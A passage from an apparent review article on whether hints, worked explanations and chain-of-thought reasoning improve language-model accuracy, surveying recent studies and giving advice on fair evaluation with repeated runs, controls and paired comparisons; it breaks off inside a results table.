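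Solvers don't reliably ignore bad help, so passing a weak model's text to a stronger one can be worse than passing on nothing. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, took the reasoning that one model had written, removed any stated answer, and put it where another model's own reasoning would normally go. On 100 medical calculations, sharing reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of that agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B scored 45% with no reasoning but 24% with the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model scored 14% with its own reasoning and 26% with GPT-OSS's.

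Hints that sometimes contain errors can help more than correct hints if they cover more of the problem. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) tested eight models on the third part of problems with three linked parts. Giving the models a correct solution to the first part raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average, and a correct solution to the second, which leads directly into the third, raised it by 8.0. Solutions to both parts from a stronger model helped more than a correct solution to either one alone, even though some contained errors. Correct solutions to both parts helped most.

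### Explanations attached to solved examples

A prompt can also contain explanations of other questions, as in Wei and colleagues' eight worked examples. These explanations show the model how to approach a type of question but give no information about the specific one it has to answer.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared sources of explanations for solved examples on six benchmarks with four models. On classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed set of labels, solved examples with explanations often led to higher accuracy than solved examples alone. Explanations from another model, or from people where the benchmark had them, helped more consistently than the solver's own. On GSM8K, the effect varied more with the model, the source and how the researchers selected the explanations.

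One selection method scored the solver's own explanations for faithfulness and kept the best as worked examples. This raised accuracy slightly on average but sometimes lowered it. If the solver guessed correctly, a faithful explanation would be that it guessed. A good worked example has to show a method that will work on the next question, and measures of faithfulness aren't designed to identify such examples.

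The researchers also deliberately attached the wrong explanations, swapping them randomly between examples or taking them from outside the task. Accuracy generally fell but did not collapse. The fall means the models were using the content of the explanations, not only their presence. The form of an explanation can't account for all of the remaining accuracy, because the prompt still showed the model several questions with their correct answers.

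Matching explanations from a strong model or a person are therefore a sensible default for worked examples. The comparison doesn't show who should write a hint about the question being asked, because a person writing such a hint may give away part of the answer, whereas explaining a solved example passes on a method.

### What supplied hints add for strong models

Most of the solvers so far have been small or old, but *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tests whether strong reasoning models also benefit from hints. It collects 23,777 puzzles that people wrote and posted, some with hints from the puzzle's author. In a pilot set of 255 puzzles, 40 had hints. Removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score on those 40 puzzles by 10.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15.0.

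These losses amount to about four puzzles for GPT-6.1 Sol and six for Opus 5.5, few enough that chance could have played a part. The other 215 puzzles had identical prompts in both runs, yet between 9 and 13 of them flipped in each direction. At that rate, about two of the 40 would flip each way even if the prompt hadn't changed. GPT-6.1 Sol's net loss therefore suggests a real effect, and Opus 5.5's is harder to attribute to chance.

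Almost all of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints, where accuracy fell by 23.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 26.3 for Opus 5.5. Accuracy on puzzles with a single hint changed by at most 4.8 points. Several hints reveal more than one hint does, but puzzle authors may also add hints because a puzzle is too obscure without them. In either case, the author knows which of many possible readings is intended, and a solver can't always work that out by reasoning for longer.

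A hint helps a stronger solver less when the solver already has the knowledge the hint supplies. Asawa and colleagues also trained an advisor for translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. They measured each translation's similarity to a reference text, and a human expert scored 51.6. The advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8.

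A hint can also target the mistakes a model tends to make. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) studied commercial models that answer questions about images. They found that the models' errors fall into recurring patterns, which different models share and which can be predicted from the input alone. They therefore trained a small model to write a hint for each input that steers the larger model away from the likely mistake without revealing the answer. A model that can't detect its own recurring errors would be poorly suited to writing such hints for itself. Their method needs one call to the larger model and no access to its internal workings. It significantly improved the accuracy of several models on questions about natural images, including models and benchmarks not used in training.

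In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) showed models varying shares of a correct solution, reworded so that it didn't state the answer. Average accuracy rose smoothly with the share revealed, and revealing more had much the same effect as using a larger model. Showing the opening part of a solution helped little until most of the solution was visible, while showing words picked at random from the whole solution helped steadily more as more words were shown.

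Results are less smooth on individual problems. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model increasing amounts of a chain of thought and found that, on 68–75% of problems, the model could succeed with a shorter extract and then fail with a longer one. The critical steps were mostly near the beginning. The apparent conflict with the finding about the opening parts of solutions may come from the difference between the texts. A model may try out its main idea early in a chain of thought, while a tidy written solution may need several lines of preparation to reach it. Hint writers should probably find and name the decisive step, wherever it comes in the solution.

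### What a self-generated hint cannot add

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, asked how a model could improve by training on its own output, since this can't create information that the model lacks. They propose that models contain "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract. A model is often better at recognising a correct response than at producing one, so it can improve by favouring the responses it rates highly. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) formally states the limit on creating new information, again for training.

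The same argument applies to a prompt. Let $X$ be the correct answer, $Q$ the question, $M$ the model and $H$ the hint. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the model generates the hint from the question, with nothing else but some randomness, then

$$I(X;\,Q,M,H)=I(X;\,Q,M)$$

The hint adds no information about the answer beyond what the question and the model together already contain. A supplied hint $H$ can depend on something outside $Q$ and $M$, so the left side can be larger.

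A hint can still improve accuracy under this limit on information. The jacket problem contains everything needed to work out 75 euros, so no hint could add information about the answer. A model that says 80 has failed to do the working, and its own hint may be enough to get it started. In competition mathematics, GPT-5.2's hints likewise didn't supply any fact that the problem left open, but they saved the small solver a long search that it would probably have got wrong.

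The limit matters in practice when the answer depends on something that neither the prompt nor the model contains, such as a word of Kalamang, a company's internal rule or the intention of a puzzle's author. A self-generated hint about any of these is a guess. A self-generated hint is worth trying if someone with plenty of time, but only the prompt and the model's knowledge, could work out the answer. Otherwise, the missing information has to come from outside.

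### Hints used only during training

Some training methods use the term "self-hint" for a hint that contains outside information. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. One common version has the model attempt each problem several times, marks each attempt right or wrong, and compares it with the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns nothing from that problem. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

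$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is about 8%. If a hint raises the chance per attempt to 30%, the chance of at least one success is about 94%.

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE, a training method that adds hints only when all of a model's attempts at a problem have failed. The model reads a reference solution, writes a plan based on it, and tries again with the plan in the prompt. If it still fails, it gets a more detailed plan. It receives no hints during testing. Three small models trained with SAGE scored 2.0, 1.2 and 1.3 points higher, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, than with the same kind of training without hints. However, SAGE took 2.3 times as long on the only model for which the paper compares training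 times.

SAGE also beat a method that used hints from GPT-5.2, by 1.3 to 2.4 points. Liao and colleagues suggest that the stronger model's hints may have revealed too much. The formula supports this, because a group is most likely to be mixed when the model succeeds about half the time. A hint that makes every attempt succeed is as useless for training as no hint. In SAGE, the model rewrites its own hints as it improves, which keeps them closer to the right difficulty. This is consistent with the information limit, because the reference solution supplies the information and the model only rewords it.

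*B-OPSD* (2026) gives its hint writer only the problem, not the solution. The hint writer produces a brief of up to 700 tokens on the relevant principles, likely pitfalls and ways to check the result. A "teacher" reads the brief and guides a "student" that doesn't see it. Nobody checks the brief for errors, so a false principle can end up in the teacher's prompt.

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a model that began writing its own hints after training on reasoning with hints inserted. Its attempts with a self-generated hint scored higher overall than those without, but mainly because it tended to write hints on problems of medium difficulty. On the 45 problems it attempted both ways, the attempts with a hint scored only slightly higher, and this doesn't establish that the hints caused the difference.

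## Choosing the tasks and models where the first step raises accuracy

If a self-generated first step can only bring out abilities a model already has, its value depends on how far the model's direct answers fall short of those abilities. This gap varies between tasks and models.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems to 38 models. Each problem came in four versions, with or without a passage irrelevant to the economics and with or without the closing sentence "Provide a complete explanation." Each model was to answer every version five times, and Akimitsu scored 45,402 of the 45,600 planned answers.

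Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 6.2 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 1.6. The true gain is probably within two standard errors of that estimate, or between about 3 and 9 points.

The study's 45,402 answers are not independent, because they cover only 60 problems and a model that gets a problem wrong once will often get it wrong again. This is especially true here because Akimitsu set the models' temperature to zero, which makes the software pick the most probable token every time. The study therefore contains much less information than 45,402 independent answers would, for which the standard error would have been below 0.5.

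The request also wasn't a strict explanation-first prompt, because a model could still state its answer and then justify it. Many models also explained without being told to. Written reasoning appeared in 58.3% of answers when the prompt didn't ask for it and in 92.8% when it did. If the request helped only by producing explanations where there would have been none, the gain on those extra answers would be

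$$\frac{6.2}{0.928-0.583}\approx 18\text{ points}$$

This estimate is probably too high, because the word "complete" may also have improved explanations that the models would have written anyway. It still shows how a small gain from an instruction to explain can hide a much larger gain from the explanation itself.

The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, and asking for an explanation did not reduce that loss. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 6.9 points without the passage and by about 5.5 points with it, a figure inferred from the overall average gain of 6.2. The difference between the two gains is small enough to be chance. A user who can tell which parts of a prompt are irrelevant may therefore raise accuracy more by deleting them than by asking for an explanation.

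Models that reason by default answered 66.5% correctly, compared with 44.3% for models with no reasoning mode. This gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because models that reason by default also tend to be newer and more capable in other ways. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both kinds of model.

A related experiment changed the problem instead of adding a distraction. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) altered one condition in each standard problem so that the usual method no longer applied. In a hypothetical example, the water in a flow calculation now moves fast enough to become turbulent, so the formula for smooth flow gives the wrong result. The researchers predicted which numbers a model would return if it still used the usual method.

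Switching on reasoning narrowed the loss for every model but never removed it. Models solved 42% of the hardest family of problems, in which the change moved the system into a different physical regime. In the clearest case, seven of the nine combinations of model and settings returned exactly the predicted wrong numbers. The models could carry out the calculation but did not check whether the method still applied. Asking the model first to state the method's assumptions addresses this mistake more directly than a general request to explain, although the experiment did not test such a step.

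### Ordinary models and reasoning models

*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction to think step by step on 198 difficult science questions, with 25 trials per question. It covered both ordinary and reasoning models.

Among the ordinary models, the largest gain was 13.5 points, though the average gain was modest. The instruction helped most when a model didn't work step by step by default. This fits Akimitsu's finding that many models explain without being asked, because an instruction can't add much to a reply that would have included the steps anyway.

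The three reasoning models' accuracy changed by +2.9, +3.1 and −3.3 points, and they took 20–80% longer to reply. They had already reasoned before writing the visible reply, so the instruction was mostly a request for more reasoning. The average gain was 0.9 points, which would not justify the extra time for most uses.

Splitting a task into explicit stages doesn't necessarily help either. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) compared 17 prompts on undergraduate thermodynamics questions, running each three times. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, while chance variation in a three-run average was only about 3 points, so the prompt did matter. However, a prompt that told the model to analyse the question and then answer it was not significantly more accurate than one that asked for everything at once. The paper suggests that prompts mainly affect how a model presents its answers and how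 stable they are, and do little to correct deeper gaps in its scientific reasoning.

### How average accuracy can rise while easy answers become less stable

Meincke and colleagues also found that step-by-step prompting made the ordinary models' answers more variable. Accuracy and variability can rise together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 98 hard ones, and a model attempts each question 25 times.

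| | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer to an easy question | 100% | 98% |
| Chance of a correct answer to a hard question | 20% | 40% |
| Average accuracy | 60.4% | 69.3% |
| Easy questions answered correctly all 25 times | 100 of 100 | about 60 of 100 |

The average rises by almost 9 points because accuracy on the hard questions improves so much. But if each attempt at an easy question succeeds with probability 0.98, all 25 succeed with probability $0.98^{25}\approx0.60$, so the model now fails at least once on about 40 questions that it used to answer correctly every time.

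A likely reason is that a direct answer to a multiple-choice question needs only a token or two, and on an easy question the model gives nearly all the probability to the right answer. A written explanation can run to hundreds of tokens. The software normally picks each token partly at random, so the explanation varies between attempts and occasionally leads to a wrong answer.

The average alone isn't enough to detect this, so some benchmarks report a second number. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of questions that invite common-sense mistakes, also measures *consistency*, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all 10 runs. In *Puzzling-Bench*, many puzzles flipped between right and wrong across two identical runs, but the flips nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points.

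Average accuracy matters most to someone who sends a model thousands of varied questions once each. For the same routine task every day, a user may prefer the direct prompt in the example, despite its lower average. Taking the most common answer from several attempts would remove nearly all the new errors on the easy questions, because a correct answer that comes up 98% of the time will almost never lose the vote, but it multiplies the computation needed.

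### Mathematics and logic compared with other tasks

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., ICLR 2025) gives the clearest division between tasks. It compares a chain of thought with direct answering, using results from over 100 papers and its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. In both sets of results, large gains came mainly from mathematics, logic and other tasks that involve manipulating symbols. Gains elsewhere were much smaller.

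On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, a chain of thought made almost no difference to accuracy unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. The equals sign matters only because it indicates that the question requires calculation. A user can apply the same check to their own questions by asking whether a careful person would need to write down an intermediate result, such as the price of the jacket after the first change. A question about which organ produces insulin has no intermediate result to write down.

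Sprague and colleagues traced much of the gain to carrying out the symbolic steps rather than setting up the problem. A software solver carried out those steps better than the model did in writing. For the jacket problem, a model could write $80\times0.75\times1.25$ and leave the arithmetic to a calculator. When such a tool is available, the most useful first step may be a formula the tool can run.

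*Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a language model to extract results from papers. It compared a chain of thought with direct answering only when both scores came from the same table, under the same conditions. The chain of thought clearly helped in mathematics, but its effect on other reasoning tasks was more mixed. The agreement is limited confirmation because both analyses draw on published results, and researchers who propose a prompt are likely to report tasks on which it works. Sprague and colleagues' own tests on 20 datasets are less subject to this bias.

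Most newer evidence comes from switching a model's reasoning mode on and off, rather than from adding an instruction to the prompt. Training a model to use this mode may also change how well it answers without it. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found that on questions with numerical answers, models with optional reasoning did worse with it switched off than older Qwen2.5 models of similar size. Comparing the two modes can therefore overstate the benefit of reasoning, but it still helps show which tasks benefit from text before the answer.

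*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested two models on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. Reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 95.5% to 98.8% and Claude Opus 4's from 95.4% to 97.9%. Nearly all of Opus 4's gain came from the logical reasoning questions, where accuracy rose by 3.9 points, compared with 0.2 on reading comprehension. GPT-5 also improved more on logical reasoning, but the difference was smaller, with gains of 3.8 points there and 2.7 on reading comprehension.

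The models had few errors left to correct, so gains of 2 or 3 points removed a large share of them. Wrong answers fell from about 47 to 12 for GPT-5 and from about 48 to 22 for Opus 4. The paper describes a gain of this size as removing about half of the remaining errors, which is right for Opus 4 but too low for GPT-5, where it removed about three-quarters. Reasoning also turned right answers into wrong ones on 3 questions for GPT-5 and 7 for Opus 4.

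The division also appears when models judge other models' replies. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judging after thinking with judging directly. In the reasoning category, models judged 16.58% of items correctly only with thinking and 1.72% only without it, a net gain of almost 15 points. In ordinary chat, both modes were right on 93.43% of items, which left little for thinking to improve. The paper recommends direct judgements for easy cases and reasoning for difficult or safety-critical ones, but a user needs a way to recognise the difficult cases beforehand.

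Tasks that depend mainly on recognition or recall show smaller and less reliable gains. If a model doesn't recognise a painting, writing more about it won't supply the painter's name. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images and found no systematic advantage for reasoning versions in literature, history, art or music. When each model had 10 attempts and needed only one correct answer, the versions without reasoning often did as well or better there.

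Hospitals translate each diagnosis into a code from a standard list. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested language models on this task with German tumour diagnoses. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3 models did not improve accuracy and often lowered it, although a looser score that gave credit for partly correct codes rose slightly. Reasoning also made the models more than 100 times slower, at 7.9 to 37 seconds per question, so it was run on only 10% of the test data, and the size of the drop is uncertain. Training the models on coding examples did help, probably because it supplied the knowledge of the codes that they lacked.

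Reasoning can still help with some factual questions. In the test by Gekhman and colleagues, the names of earlier kings of Nepal could lead the model to the next one, whereas few related facts would lead it to an arbitrary code. The amount of reasoning is also a poor guide to how much it helps. On simple questions that a model might overthink, *OptimalThinkingBench* found no significant correlation across subjects between how much longer a model thought and how much its accuracy improved.

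### Tasks on which explanations may lower accuracy

*WordPolo* (2026) is weaker evidence than it looks that requiring explanations lowers accuracy. In it, a model guesses at a secret word and after each guess learns how close the two words are in meaning, as a rank among roughly 317,000 words. If the secret word is "mirror", "glass" would presumably rank much better than "tractor". When o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, had to explain itself, its success rate fell from 62% to 48%.

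The test had only 50 puzzles, so this is a fall from 31 solved puzzles to 24. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{50}+\frac{0.48\times0.52}{50}}\approx0.099$$

or 9.9 points. The gap of 14 points is about 1.4 standard errors. If explanations had no effect at all, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 33 points to a gain of about 5. (If both runs used the same puzzles, a test that compares them puzzle by puzzle could give a different result.)

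Requiring explanations could still plausibly hurt performance in such a game, because a player who has explained why the secret word must be a piece of furniture may keep guessing furniture after the ranks have stopped improving. The result is a good reason to test required explanations in guessing games, but it is too uncertain to justify a rule against them.

Evidence is mixed for *theory of mind* tasks, in which a model has to work out what someone in a story believes or wants. For example, it might have to say where Anna will look for her keys if somebody moved them while she was out. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same series on three benchmarks. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, but worse in every comparison on ToMATO and in most on HiToM. The models in each pair had different training,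 so the written reasoning may not have caused all of these differences.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favourable, finding that reasoning helped models answer such questions more robustly, though it could not determine by how much. It also observes that a model with reasoning switched off differs from one never trained to reason, and that asking a model why it gave a response affects its performance on these tests. Both papers can be right, since a model can give steadier answers without being more accurate on every benchmark. Theory-of-mind results currently depend so much on the choice of benchmark that neither paper supports a general recommendation.

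*BrainBench* tested models on common-sense traps in 20 categories. In the hardest category, where eight models averaged 40.0% accuracy, a detail such as a short distance distracts the model from a physical requirement. For example, a model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away might recommend walking, although the car has to be there. In another category, models recommended using a broken device for a task it could no longer perform.

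Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by 20 points in one category. That drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because each category contains only a small part of the benchmark, and with 20 categories and two models, some large swings will occur by chance. The overall gains are more reliable, and they suggest that reasoning helps a little with these traps but doesn't prevent many of the mistakes.

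A model can reach a wrong answer by making an early mistake and then defending it or building on it instead of correcting it. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong answers to mathematics problems from four models and classified 89% of them as cases of this kind. The share was 80% for the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B. The paper argues that the model should then discard its text from the mistake onward and restart from that point, because adding more reasoning leaves the mistake in its context.

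The 89% describes only wrong answers, so it doesn't show that reasoning usually goes wrong, or that the same models would have solved those problems by answering directly. It suggests that telling a model to "think longer" is a poor way to fix an error in its first step. Starting a new conversation is the simplest way for the user to remove that error from the context.

Writing out steps before answering is unlikely to lower accuracy on tasks about individual letters. A model processes tokens that often contain several letters, so it can't count the letters in a word directly. Writing the letters out gives it a separate token for each. In 2022, writing out steps helped LaMDA join the last letters of words. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters counted characters in 200 random strings without an error when it could reason and had four examples in the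 prompt. It made a few mistakes on 200 English strings. Those scores cover only valid responses, and they don't measure how much reasoning improved accuracy.

A survey, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), lists tasks where explaining first is more likely to lower accuracy, including describing faces, picking up a hidden grammar from examples and learning rules that have exceptions. Psychologists have found that deliberation can also worsen people's performance on some tasks of this kind. Much of the relevant pattern in these tasks is hard to put into words, so a verbal explanation may leave out what matters and still influence the answer.

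### Models released in late 2026

There is little direct evidence on whether a first step raises accuracy in the newest models, partly because users can no longer switch reasoning off in several of them. In those models, researchers can't compare explaining first with answering directly. They can only test whether a visible explanation adds anything to the reasoning the model already does.

In the clearest late-2026 result, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse on *Puzzling-Bench* without the puzzle authors' hints. This doesn't show that either model would benefit from writing its own hints.

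The closest evidence on self-generated explanations still comes from the three reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested in 2025, although those models are now old. Newer models probably gain less on the same questions because they make fewer mistakes. GPT-5 with reasoning made only about 12 errors on the 1,037 law-school questions, so even a perfect instruction could have raised its accuracy by no more than 1.2 percentage points. Harder tasks could still show an effect, but this would need to be tested.

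### A guide by task and model

| Task and model | What to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or formal logic, ordinary model | Ask for the working before the answer, and use a calculator or solver where possible | *To CoT or not to CoT?* found most of the large gains here |
| Hard science questions, ordinary model | Ask for steps, and check that easy questions stay correct over repeated runs | Meincke and colleagues found gains of up to 13.5 points, with more variable answers |
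| Hard science questions, reasoning model | Leave out the instruction unless a test shows a gain | Meincke and colleagues found changes of −3.3 to +3.1 points for 20–80% more time |
| Logical arguments, model with optional reasoning | Switch reasoning on | *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* found gains of 3.8 and 3.9 points |
| Judging other models' replies, model with optional reasoning | Use reasoning for difficult cases and direct judgements for ordinary chat | *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found the largest benefits on difficult items |
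| Assigning codes from a long list, model with optional reasoning | Answer directly, and supply the missing knowledge or train the model on examples | *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* found no gain in accuracy from reasoning |
| Prompts with irrelevant material, either type of model | Delete the material before asking for an explanation | Akimitsu found a loss of 12.3 points that the request didn't shrink |
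| Familiar problems with a changed condition, model with optional reasoning | Switch reasoning on, and check that the usual method still applies | *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* found that reasoning reduced the loss but didn't remove it |
| Questions about what people believe, either type of model | Compare both approaches on examples close to the real task | *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* found opposite results on different benchmarks |
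| Obscure puzzles, reasoning model from late 2026 | Supply hints from someone who knows what the author intended | *Puzzling-Bench* found lower accuracy without such hints |

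## Running a fair test of the accuracy gain

Published results rarely show whether starting with a hint or explanation will improve a particular model's accuracy on a particular task. Anyone who needs to know has to test it, and most of the difficulty is in choosing what to compare the new prompt with.

### Fix the questions and the scoring

The number of questions depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for tests in which both conditions answer the same $n$ questions:

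$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gain to detect, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the number of answers per question under each prompt. The $\sigma^2$ terms measure how much the score on a single question varies between attempts, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true gain varies between questions. The squared bracket is about 7.85 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. Detecting a gain of 3 points then takes about 969 questions if $\omega^2=1/9$ and scores don't vary between attempts, values that Miller calls fictional but reasonable.

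The scoring rule can matter more than the prompt. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B one worked example and had it solve grade-school problems. Its solutions scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer after four hash signs, and the same solutions scored 86.9% when the researchers had the model restate its final number.

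Adding a first step changes the format of the reply, which makes scoring the wrong answer more likely. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight prompts on ten multiple-choice datasets. One prompt had the model invent and answer related questions before the real one. Scoring the first answer in the reply instead of the last changed that prompt's score by more than 30 points, but changed no other prompt's score by more than 0.2 points. Reading a few dozen replies to each prompt by hand would catch errors of this size.

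The limit on reply length also needs to be generous, because a reply that runs out of room before the answer counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, splits accuracy into two factors:

$$\text{accuracy}=\text{share of replies finished}\times\text{accuracy of finished replies}$$

Yang compared 20 reasoning models with the models they were developed from. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, differences in how often the models finished their replies accounted for 82% of the change in scores. An explanation-first prompt uses more tokens than direct answering, so a tight limit can hide a real gain. Reporting the share of finished replies alongside accuracy helps readers spot this problem.

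### Run every prompt several times

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between repeated answers from the noise that comes from which questions happen to be in the test. If $A$ is the score and $x$ the question, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A)=\operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[A\mid x]\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(A\mid x)\big]$$

Averaging several answers per question shrinks only the last term. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant with one answer per problem and no pairing. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

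Ignoring changes in accuracy between runs is a common error. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran ten prompting strategies 30 times each. On questions that need facts from several articles, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of runs, so comparing single runs would fairly often have ranked them wrongly. Results vary more on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. On the 2024 AIME, one more correct answer adds about 3 points.

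Potatmitis and colleagues found about as much variation at temperature zero as at 0.7, so setting the temperature to zero may not help. Miller also advises against it because it can turn noise that repeated runs would average away into noise that they can't. Suppose a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. The variance of those chances is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions rises to 1/4.

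Repeated answers to one question, as with Akimitsu's 60 problems, aren't independent, so it is best to average the scores for each question first and compute the standard error from those averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. It also describes a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same model. Here, that means running direct answering twice and treating the second batch as if it came from a new prompt. If the second batch scores 3 points higher than the first, a 3-point gain from hints is weak evidence that hints help.

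### Add controls

A higher score after a hint can have several causes, and each control isolates one of them. The table uses made-up wording for the jacket problem.

| Control | What the model gets or writes before answering | What the control tests |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | Only the question, with no instruction about reasoning | Whether the model would have reasoned anyway |
| Filler | A row of dots as long as the hint | Whether extra computation is enough |
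| Borrowed hint | "Turn each job's hours into dollars before adding." | Whether the mere format of a hint is enough |
| Supplied hint | "The rise is a quarter of the sale price." | How much a good hint could add |

A common error is to forbid all reasoning in the baseline and allow it after the hint. The measured gain from the hint then includes the whole benefit of the reasoning. Other weak baselines also inflate gains. Pushkin and colleagues tested Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics, on GSM8K. It scored 83.8% when given only the question, and at most 74.2% with the human-written worked examples that developers often use in benchmark tests. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the bare question raised the score to 86.1%. The instruction would seem to add about 12 points if compared with the worked examples, but it added only 2.3 to the model's default score.

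Preet and colleagues found the same dependence on the baseline. In eight set-ups where the model wasn't already reasoning, five prompts that asked for reasoning beat a request for the answer alone by 3.9 to 4.7 points. The elaborate prompts did no better than an ordinary chain of thought, which scored 52.7% against 53.0% for the best of the five. In four set-ups with reasoning switched on, none of the five beat asking for the answer alone. Even when the researchers requested no reasoning, GPT-5 reasoned on 18.2% of questions, according to the logs, so the token counts are worth checking.

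Early models seemed to gain nothing from meaningless filler text, such as LaMDA's row of dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) then trained small models to use dots in place of reasoning on two algorithmic puzzles that the models couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately. The models learned to use the dots only with specially designed training data, so the experiment showed that filler can help, but not that it helps ordinary models.

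Newer models can benefit without such training. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems with no written reasoning. It solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt included filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. This fits the gain Gekhman and colleagues found from a repeated "Let me think."

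Repetition did not help in the tests by Preet and colleagues. Accuracy fell from 48.3% to 47.1% without reasoning and from 70.8% to 70.5% with it. They describe the larger drop as not significant, although their table gives a p-value of 0.017. Their non-reasoning models came from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families, and many of their questions tested knowledge more than calculation. Either difference could explain the conflict with Greenblatt's result. The filler control therefore has to use the same model and task as the hint test, with as many filler tokens as the hint has and in the same position.

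**Borrowed hint.** A hint from another problem keeps the form of a hint but loses the relevant content, much like the swapped explanations in worked examples. It can also mislead the model. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) tested hints about who or what plays which role in an image. In a made-up example, the matching hint would say that the dog is chasing the cat, and the swapped hint that the cat is chasing the dog. Qwen3 scored 4.95 points higher with matching hints than with swapped ones. Compared with no hint, though, matching hints lowered accuracy by 0.72 points and swapped hints lowered it by 5.66, so nearly all of the gap came from the harm done by swapped hints. Without the no-hint condition, the gap would have looked like a benefit of matching hints.

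The format can also help by itself. An NVIDIA model gave fewer invalidly formatted answers when it had hints, which accounted for part of its gain. A borrowed hint could preserve that benefit, and a better scoring rule might make it unnecessary.

If a model's own hints don't improve its accuracy, the hints may be poor, or the problems may be ones that no hint would help with. Giving the model good hints from another source can show which explanation is right. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, a reasoning model produced acceptable solutions to 768 of 2,500 competition problems unaided. It completed another 1,362 with hints from a second model that had a reference solution. On the remaining 370, it ignored or contradicted every hint until its attempts ran out. Crediting all 1,362 to the hints would overstate their effect, because the model also got more attempts, some of which might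 have succeeded without hints. A fair test gives the model the same number of attempts with and without the supplied hints.

### Compare the results in pairs

In this invented example, a model answers 400 problems twice, once with a direct prompt and once with a hint-first prompt. The hint-first prompt asks for a hint and then only the answer, so that step-by-step working doesn't affect the comparison. The model solves 240 problems with the direct prompt and 260 with the hint-first prompt.

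| | Correct with hint | Wrong with hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct with direct answering** | 210 | 30 |
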